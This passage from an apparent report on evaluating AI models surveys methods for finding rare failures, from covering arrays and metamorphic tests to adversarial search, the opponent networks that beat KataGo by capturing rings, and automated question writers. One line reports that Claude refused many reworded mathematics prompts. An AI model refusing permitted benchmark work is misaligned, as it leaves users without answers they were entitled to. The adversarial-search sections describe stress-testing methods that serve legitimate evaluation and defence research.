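Stratified sampling changes how many tests come from each group of inputs, but it still draws them from a pool, and some inputs are so rare that no pool is likely to contain them. In 12,345,678,905 + 87,654,321,095 = 100,000,000,000, the units digits add up to 10 and the digits in each of the other ten columns add up to 9, so the carry from the units ripples through all ten. In a random sum, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, and a carry arrives from the right about half the time. A carry passes through ten given columns about 5 times in 100 billion, so a billion random tests would have only a 5% chance of including such a sum. But anyone who knows how addition works can write one by picking a number and subtracting it from a round one.

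Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small models, some of which solved random sums but failed on sums of the same length with long carries. Long carries may also be more common in practice than in random sums. For example, two percentages that add up to exactly 100, such as 38.1 and 61.9, always produce a long carry.

A tester who knows the structure can also build a control. Changing the final 5 of the first number to a 4 makes the answer 99,999,999,999, with no carries. If a model keeps failing sums with carries and passing the matching sums without them, the carrying is the likely cause, since the numbers being added have the same length and nearly all the same digits.

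### Templates

A template is a question with blanks, together with rules for filling them and a formula for the answer. In one example, reproduced in *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026), the question is how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some shrimps. If the cook peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 at a time in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The number of shrimps must be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. Even with this rule, the permitted ranges allow about 2,100 sets of numbers, not counting changes to the cook's name or the food.

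Testers of language software already had simpler templates, which mostly swapped words. *CheckList* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) used them in tests organised by capability, such as handling negation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole calculations. It turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

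Scores varied from set to set, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi problem comes from another part of their study, in which irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

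### What remains of the GSM-Symbolic results

The variation between sets is no more than chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the variants. If it had an independent 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about 17 points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this criticism and also tests whether models scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models, while three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. The results for all the models together gave weak evidence of a decline.

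Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, which let them compare each question with its own variants. Performance changed significantly in eight models, where chance would produce about one. But the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The causes also seemed to differ between models. The drop disappeared for phi-2 when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, and for gemma-2b when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. Only two models seemed to rely purely on memorised patterns.

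Apple had not released its versions of the questions with irrelevant remarks added, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. Accuracy on all 945 fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One rejected remark said that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which could be due to chance. A sample of 117 cannot rule out a drop of a few points, but GPT-4o's drop in the original study was much larger, from 94.9% to 63.0%.

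So the study is poor evidence that models cannot reason, and its templates needed more care. A tester who wants to vary only the surface of a question has to keep the numbers in the same range and check that the answer stays the same.

Random fillings can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the fillings that a model handled worst, changing one blank at a time. They guided the search by how far the model's written solution departed from its correct solutions to the same template. On open models from 2024, this produced drops in performance up to five times as large as random fillings did. Failures within a template may also be concentrated. In three cases, Kim and colleagues traced 81–86% of the failures to a single value of one blank.

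Templates can vary the logic of a question as well as its numbers. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, generated puzzles around a hidden contradiction. In a small puzzle of this type, if Ann is on the blue team then Bob is too, and if Bob is on it then Ann is not. If Ann is not on it then Cal is, and if Cal is on it then so is Ann. Ann can therefore be neither on the team nor off it. The generator can lengthen this loop, shuffle the statements or add harmless ones without removing the contradiction, so the right answer is always known. Qwen3-Next recognised the contradiction every time in puzzles with 5 statements, but only 77% of the time with 100. Es-sebbani and colleagues also found that accuracy changed sharply when they altered the structure but kept the size fixed, which a test that varied only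 size would miss.

### Boundary values

Many rules change at a threshold. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more, and a model treats this as "more than 50". It will be wrong only for orders of exactly 50. If orders are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 items, a randomly chosen order has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the mistake, whereas a tester who tries 49, 50 and 51 will find it. Tsiokos's small networks made most of their misreadings close to a threshold.

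Some thresholds come from the model's design. The Llama3 models represent 999 as one token and 1,000 as two, so sums on either side of 1,000 are worth testing more, even though 1,000 is not a special threshold in arithmetic.

Software testers also try inputs just outside the range that a program can handle, such as a zero where it will divide. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what a program will do with a given input. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.12% of 684 programs on their original inputs. When the inputs were altered so that the program stopped with an error, it predicted an error only 14.77% of the time. The smaller GPT-5 Nano did so 73.16% of the time, so the task was feasible. A test set containing only inputs that run normally would miss this large, easily described pocket of failure.

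### Covering arrays

Boundary tests usually change one thing at a time, but some failures appear only when several features occur together. With ten features that are each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* of the features, or factors. For *t* = 2, six tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
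|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first of the six tests leaves out all ten features. Each feature appears in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so any two features appear together at least once. Because the sets differ, each of the two features also appears at least once without the other.

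The six tests, which include every pair of feature values, are modestly better than six random combinations of the same features. If each feature is present half the time, six random tests include any given pair of values 82% of the time. The gain over sampling real questions is far larger when the features are rare in use. Suppose the ten features are things like a typing error, a negative number and an irrelevant remark, and each occurs independently in 1% of real questions. Two given features then occur together in only 1 real question in 10,000, but the six tests include every such pair.

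Some combinations make no sense, and the array has to leave them out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with a choice of three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

### How many factors a failure needs

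Covering arrays rest on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few factors, and there is good evidence for this in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite an analysis by Kuhn and colleagues of fault reports from several projects, in which testing all pairs of factors could have detected over 70% of the faults and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that testing combinations of six factors would catch nearly all faults.

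The evidence from AI models is mixed. The most detailed comes from *M3-Test*, in which Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Each of the 1,500 questions therefore had 20 altered pictures, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, black, when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few misread letters, but answered brown when both occurred together.

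Qwen2.5-VL passed 540 questions in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed on 0.5% of the combinations of changes for these questions, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one failing combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.4% and 25.8%. When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations, about 90% failed again, so most of these failures were systematic.

Smaller sets of tests missed many of them. Wan and Wang tried all 25 pairings of the strongest picture changes with the strongest wording changes. Of the questions that passed these as well, 14.1% still failed on some other combination for Qwen2.5-VL, and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. Trying all 100 combinations of equal strength still left 8.1% and 7.1%. They also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations, by the share of vulnerable questions that each one found:

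| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Those that most often made other models fail | 80% | 80% |

The covering array did better than random choice but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. It had four factors, the type and strength of the picture change and the type and strength of the wording change, and many failures depended on a particular combination of all four. Counting each altered picture and each altered wording as one value reduces the factors to two, but covering every pair then takes all 400 tests. The best method used results from other models, which takes little computation if those results already exist, but collecting them from scratch took more than 300,000 model calls.

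The results in *TESTIFAI* (Arif et al., 2026) are more favourable to the assumption. Arif et al. measured the accuracy of four vision models and one text model under one or two kinds of change at a time, then used the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The error was below 7 percentage points overall, but almost 11 when three strong changes were combined. However, these accuracies are averages over at least 1,000 inputs. Tests of paired changes may predict an average well without showing which inputs fail, and Wan and Wang's results suggest that such tests often don't show this.

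The number of factors also depends on how the tester describes the input. Suppose a model fails only when a carry passes through ten columns, and the six-test array has ten features, one for whether each column adds up to 9. No test in the array has all ten features, so the model passes every test. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout gives an equally valid array that includes the failing sum, so catching the failure depends on which version the tester happens to use. A tester who instead treats the length of the longest carry as a single factor needs only one test with the value 10.

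### Inputs that must agree

All these methods need the right answer to each test, which can be hard to obtain. Testers can avoid this by using a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the answers to two related inputs must compare. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, a model that gives different answers to the two sums must be wrong about at least one. The rule need not require equal answers; for example, doubling every price on a bill should double the total. GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong, and a tester without a calculator could have noticed this by also asking for 82 × 127, unless the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

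A relation misses any error that affects both inputs in the same way. The hypothetical model that ignores units would rank 900 grams as heavier than 2 kilograms in either order, so swapping them would not reveal the error. Rewriting 2 kilograms as 2,000 grams would reveal it, because this changes the number and the unit but not the weight. A good relation therefore changes something that a faulty heuristic might use but that should not affect the answer.

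Many robustness tests rely on the fact that small changes in spelling or layout should not change the answer. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points, with 100 questions per test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems with 13 text transformations. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while most leading commercial models held up well. Claude was the exception because it refused many of the altered prompts. Testers should count refusals separately, because a refusal fails the user but doesn't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

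The relation must also hold for the altered inputs. Wan and Wang never edited words that contained digits, negations or directions, and two people who checked 300 altered questions agreed that every one kept its meaning. Without such checks, a spelling test can go wrong in the same way the irrelevant remarks did.

### Counting active neurons

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. The 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. Later measures are finer. One defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)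 divides the range of each neuron's activity during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), says the field assumes that tests which activate more of a network will also find more of its errors. The survey still lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Wan and Wang cite a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, which found that increasing neuron coverage does not necessarily find more defects.

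The arithmetic research suggests why a test that activates every neuron can still miss failures. Llama3-8B's wrong answers seemed to come from many neurons that together supported the right answer too weakly. A tester could have activated all of those neurons with problems the model solves and never tried a combination that fails. Testing pairs of neurons comes closer to the cause, but a model with thousands of neurons in each layer has far too many pairs to cover, and the tester couldn't interpret most of them.

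### When the designer picks the wrong factors

All these designs cover only the combinations that the tester thought to describe, and other factors may affect the model's performance. Few testers would have guessed that GPT-5 adds more accurately when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Even a sensible factor may affect one model and not another. In the ICLR Blogposts experiments, each extra carry reduced Llama-3-8B's odds of getting a sum right by about 19%, but carries had no clear effect on Phi-3.5-mini.

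Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, show how much can depend on one factor. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a fourth factor from a second network trained to compress digit images. An image counted as uncovered if two of its values never occurred together in the training images. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones.

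Without rotation, the fourth factor, coverage had no correlation with error. Rotating an image does not change the digit and hardly changes the other two factors, so those three factors could not be used to identify what made the images difficult. A tester who chose only the three obvious factors could have covered every pair without learning anything about rotation.

Testers can partly guard against overlooked factors by varying everything the design does not specify. If a test needs a long carry, the tester can choose the digits, length and wording at random each time and record them. Failures may then correlate with a property that nobody had listed as a factor. It also helps to include some ordinary random inputs, because a repeatable failure among them that fits none of the listed factors suggests that the list is incomplete.

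## Adversarial and adaptive search for failures

In an adaptive search, each test depends on how the model did on earlier ones, whereas covering arrays and boundary tests are chosen before the model answers anything. A tester who has overlooked an important factor may therefore still discover it from the model's mistakes.

### How the search works

The search generates an input, runs the model on it and scores the result. It keeps the inputs on which the model failed or came close to failing, varies them slightly and repeats the process with the variants. Suppose a model gets one 50-digit sum right in all ten runs and another in only seven. The search would change a few digits of the second sum and keep any variant that the model gets right less often. Mondorf and colleagues searched their templates in much the same way.

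Small steps help only if the score changes as the search gets nearer to a failure. If a pocket of failures has perfectly sharp edges, the inputs just outside it pass every time, so the search needs something other than the score to find it.

Once it has found a failure, a search can waste its budget on near copies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, deal with this in a system where one language model writes questions for another. Each new question builds on an earlier one, and to choose an earlier question *v*, the system calculates

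*F*/*n* + β√(ln *N*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of new questions already built on *v*, *F* is how many of those the tested model failed, and *N* is the same count as *n* for the question that *v* was built on. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions that the search has hardly used. If *N* is 20 and β is 0.5, a question with 6 failures from 10 new questions scores 0.87. One with a single failure from 2 new questions scores 1.11, so the search builds on it next.

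### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that a model's training history can help reveal its failures. They tested programs that had learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each test, or episode, began with a random track or posture, and the program failed if the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell.

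The median humanoid program failed about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for its own failures to be used to train a failure predictor. But earlier versions of the same program, saved during training, had failed much more often, so the researchers trained the predictor on those failures. They drew a batch of random starting points, ran only the one predicted most likely to cause a failure, and repeated this until the program failed.

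| Task | Random testing, expected cost of one failure | Guided search, expected cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |

These are medians over five programs per task. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall once, more than the program needed for its whole training.

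The predictor reduces the testing needed by far more than the factor of two that Chen and Merkel proved to be the limit for testers who don't know where the failures are, because it indicates where they are likely to be. It also chooses only among starting points from the target distribution, so the failures it finds could all occur in use. However, it would miss a weakness unlike any that the earlier versions had shown. A cruder method, which reran the starting points that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoid programs. Uesato and colleagues treat estimating the failure rate as a separate problem, which requires the weighting described in the next section.

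### An opponent trained to beat one program

The strongest evidence for failure pockets in a very capable system comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second network, the opponent, against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the opponent learned only from its own moves. Because the copy never changed, the opponent could learn to exploit KataGo's particular mistakes without learning to play well. A new network would lose every game to a strong program, so the opponent started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position,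 but they did not use its weights in the attack.

The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. When they retrained it against the repaired program, it learned to exploit a different weakness.

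This second opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

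The opponent is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its attack from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Other people have used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. The weakness therefore lies in a type of position that a person can recognise, not in one lucky sequence of moves.

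This is very close to the conjectured pattern of near-perfect average performance with a small, describable area of failure. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Their win rates come from games in which the opponent steered play towards a ring, so they are little help in estimating how often KataGo would blunder in ordinary games. Language models learn differently, so the result does not show that they have equally severe weaknesses.

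### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. After the opponent trained further, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, still by capturing rings.

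Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, KataGo and its opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that its original type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones was safe, and that this rule failed on large groups.

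| Defence | Search steps per move | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with positions from newer attacks added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games at 65,536 steps. A new opponent trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 steps but 4% at 4,096.

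All nine opponents in the alternating rounds won by capturing rings, which varied in size or in the stones inside them. These differences would hardly matter to a human player. KataGo learned to handle most of the variations it had met, but not ring captures in general. To look for a different weakness, Tseng and colleagues restarted training from an early copy of the opponent that had not yet learned to capture rings. The resulting opponent exploited KataGo's tendency to sometimes give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

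A defence therefore needs testing against an opponent trained after the defence was in place. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixing transformer layers into a Go network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The improvement is large, but the test used 24 existing games, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

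New attacks have also succeeded against repaired models outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, but a new attacker found another weak point. Quality-diversity search is a different way to find varied failures. It keeps the most damaging example of each type instead of only the worst overall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it to find situations in which game-playing programs go wrong, without training an opponent.

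### Questions written to fool a model

For language models, the adversaries were at first mostly people. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, used hired writers to produce examples that a model would get wrong but another person would get right. The model had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The writers were not experts, but they were very good at finding weaknesses. Retraining the model between rounds made it harder for them to reuse old tricks. Dynabench, a web platform, later extended the method to other language tasks.

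Questions collected in this way make a poor benchmark. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that such questions guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure. The questions are also unfair to the model that the writers were trying to fool. Suppose model A fails 50 of 1,000 questions and model B fails 100, with 20 failures in common. If a tester keeps only the 50 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although A is the better model.

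*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in small experiments on ANLI and a similar dataset called AdversarialQA. Questions collected against stronger models lowered the scores of all the models tested, but disproportionately lowered the score of the model used as the adversary.

Searching for failures biases the score, but a model that repeatedly gives a wrong answer to a valid question has a systematic failure, however the tester found the question. To learn how common such failures are, the tester can describe the group that the failed questions seem to belong to and draw a new random sample from it, which will also include questions the model gets right.

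For example, a search might find several wrong answers about dates around the end of February. If the model then fails 60 of 200 new questions drawn at random from that group, its failure rate on the group is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. If 1 in 1,000 of users' questions belong to the group, these failures add about 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The new sample also guards against a false pattern in the original failures, which a later section covers. But comparing models on this sample still wouldn't be entirely fair, because the tester chose the group based on one model's mistakes. It would be fairer to search every model equally hard for failures and test them all on every group found.

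### Automated test writers

Language models can now write test problems in place of people. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes a system that gives Llama-3.3-70B each problem in a mathematics benchmark five times and keeps only the problems the model fails every time, which removes most random failures. A language model then guesses which skills the remaining problems have in common and writes new problems that need those skills.

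*STELLAR* (2026) breaks a request into features of style, content and distortion (such as a typing error). It then imitates natural selection by combining and altering the features of the requests that gave the worst results. In two case studies, it found substantially more failing inputs than random search.

ProbeLLM's question writer uses web searches and short programs to work out the right answers. To reach a new topic, the system groups the earlier questions by subject and gives the writer one from each group, with an instruction to write something different. With 100 questions for each of four benchmarks, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 failed 75% of the questions on average, and GPT-5.2 from December 2025 failed 29%. GPT-3.5-turbo's failures fell into 16 groups and GPT-5.2's into 5, one of which concerned a narrow topic in spectroscopy. Each question cost less than 10 cents.

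The search deliberately returned to topics that had caused trouble, so these percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. They also depend on which model wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B.

The groups are weaker evidence of pockets than they look, because a search that keeps varying failed questions will produce clusters of similar failures even if the model does no worse on that topic than on others. ProbeLLM compares failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model got right, to reduce the risk of describing the group too broadly. For the five models that Huang and colleagues checked, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit any group.

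### Checking the failures

An automated search can also mistake a correct answer for a failure when the reference answer is wrong. People who checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions judged 93.6% of them answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with the language model's marking every time. But if 6.4% of the reference answers used to test GPT-5.2 were wrong, those errors could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

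Most of the failures that an automated judge flags can be false. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models kept to their documented behaviour when the wording of prompts changed. Its automated judge flagged 312 possible failures, but people confirmed only 19 of them. The prompts in that study did not depend on earlier results. In an adaptive search, a faulty judge could do more damage, because the search would keep returning to the kind of question that the judge marks wrongly. People should therefore check some of the failures while the search is still running.

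Deciding which failures matter is also hard to automate. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a model generated tasks to explore what models can and cannot do. Crowd workers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, too many for the label to be a useful filter, and the model's own predictions of what people would find surprising were unreliable, so the researchers chose the surprising tasks by hand.

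### When a search finds nothing

Unlike a random sample with no failures, a search that finds none puts no upper bound on the failure rate, because it may have missed a pocket of failures. In three of the nine rounds of the Go experiments, the new opponent did poorly against the latest version of KataGo, as if the defence had worked. But the final opponent could beat those versions too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier opponents had probably got stuck during training.

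A tester can measure how good a search is by planting failures for it to find. For instance, a small program between the search and the model could replace the right answer with a wrong one whenever both numbers in a multiplication end in 7. If the search would find a real pocket of failures with probability *s*, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − *s*. If the tester initially puts the probability of a pocket at 50%, finding nothing lowers it to 9% when *s* is 90%, but only to 44% when *s* is 20%. A few successes are not enough to establish a high *s*, because a search that finds ten planted failures out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

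Planted failures also have to resemble real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examined a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. Checks by a language model withheld 70–90% of the planted errors of the kinds they covered, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught all 50 planted failures in one test, but the researchers point out that they had planted exactly the faults its rules check for. Both studies tested detection rather than search, but a search's score could be inflated for the same reason if its designer also chose the planted failures.

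*CatchBench* (2026) plants faults in records of AI agents' work. It requires each fault to match a documented type of failure and checks that nothing else about the altered record gives the fault away. A planted failure can be unrealistically hard for a search to find, as well as unrealistically easy. The program that spoils answers ending in 7 leaves all the neighbouring answers intact, so a search that relies on near misses has nothing to guide it, whereas a real weakness might also make the model less reliable on neighbouring cases. The tester could avoid this problem by running the search on an older model with a known weakness, provided nobody has used that weakness to design the search.

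## Estimating failure rates too small for random sampling

A search can show that a model has a rare failure, but measuring how often it happens by random sampling can take an enormous number of tests. After *n* random tests, the standard error of an estimated failure rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error ε of one in a million, a tester needs

*n* ≈ *p*/ε² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷,

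or 10 million tests. These would produce about 100 failures, and a standard error of 10% of the rate. It always takes about 100 failures to reach that relative precision, so a model that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many tests. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 is cheaper. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure are enough. But a clean result doesn't show which of two very reliable models is better.

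### Weighting each failure

Active testing, described earlier, is a form of importance sampling. The tests come from a proposal distribution *Q*, which makes failures more common than they are under the target distribution *P*. (The formula for the failure rate near the start used *Q* for the target distribution, but *P* is usual here.) Each failure then counts as *P*/*Q* of a failure. If *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from *N* tests *Z*₁ to *Z*_N is

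(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Zᵢ*) *P*(*Zᵢ*)/*Q*(*Zᵢ*).

Suppose a model fails on every question about leap years, which make up 1 in 10,000 questions in use, and on no others. A tester who suspects this draws half of 1,000 tests from leap-year questions and half from the target distribution. Leap-year questions are then about 5,000 times as common in the sample as in use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Dividing the roughly 500 failures by 5,000, and then by the 1,000 tests, gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01%, which is correct. The standard error is about 3% of that rate. Random sampling would need about 10 million tests to be as precise.

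The estimate is unbiased if *Q* gives some probability to every input the model might fail on. Neyman allocation also puts more tests where they reduce the estimate's error most, but the tester must define the strata beforehand. Here the tester has to find the failure-prone inputs first.

### Learning a proposal from failures

Kim and colleagues did this for arithmetic word problems. They wrote nine templates in the style of GSM-Symbolic, each with about 100,000 possible problems, and tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They decided each model's answer to a problem by majority vote over 4 to 24 runs and counted ties as failures. To save computing time, they stored 16 to 40 answers per problem and drew the votes from those.

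The failures were concentrated. In a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from problems in which the water part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, although no conversion was needed. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Asked for 2/7 of half of 168 balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. In a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 units of area, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

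To measure concentration, Kim and colleagues compared the share of failures at each value of a blank with the share expected if failures were spread evenly. They added up the differences and halved the total, so 0 means an even spread. With larger votes, Gemini's result on the harvest template reached 0.983 for the number of fruits per unit of area, which has 60 possible values, and 0.889 for the area, which has nine. These are the highest possible results (1 − 1/60 and 1 − 1/9), so all the remaining failures must have involved the same two numbers, evidently 35 and 43. With 16 votes, Gemini failed 0.095% of all problems from the template. Since that pair occurs in one problem in 540, Gemini failed about half of the problems containing it. A random sample of 1,000 problems from the template would contain about one failure.

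Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, filling each blank independently, and run the model on them.
3. Keep the failures. If there are none, leave the probabilities alone and draw another batch.
4. Weight each failure by *P*/*Q*, and work out what share of the weighted failures has each value of each blank.
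5. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards that share, then return to step 2. Stop after ten rounds.
6. Mix the result with the target distribution, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the final draws.

The juggling template has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a probability of about 3%. If 82% of the weighted failures involve 2/7 in every round, its probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten. The mixing in the last step prevents extreme weights. If 10% of the draws come from the target distribution, no failure can have a weight above ten.

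### How much it saved

Kim and colleagues compared how many problems, including those used for learning, each method needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The table gives some of the results when 10% of the final draws came from the target distribution.

| Model and template | Votes | Failure rate | Concentration of failures | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvesting fruit | 16 | 0.095% | 1.0 | 156-fold |
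| Qwen, harvesting fruit | 16 | 0.31% | 0.9 | 17-fold |
| Qwen, fish on a shark | 16 | 0.061% | 0.9 | 16-fold |
| gpt-oss, juggling balls | 24 | 0.034% | 0.9 | 4.5-fold |
| Qwen, rolling dice | 16 | 7.2% | 0.5 | 1.9-fold |
| Gemini, popping popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 0.2 | None |

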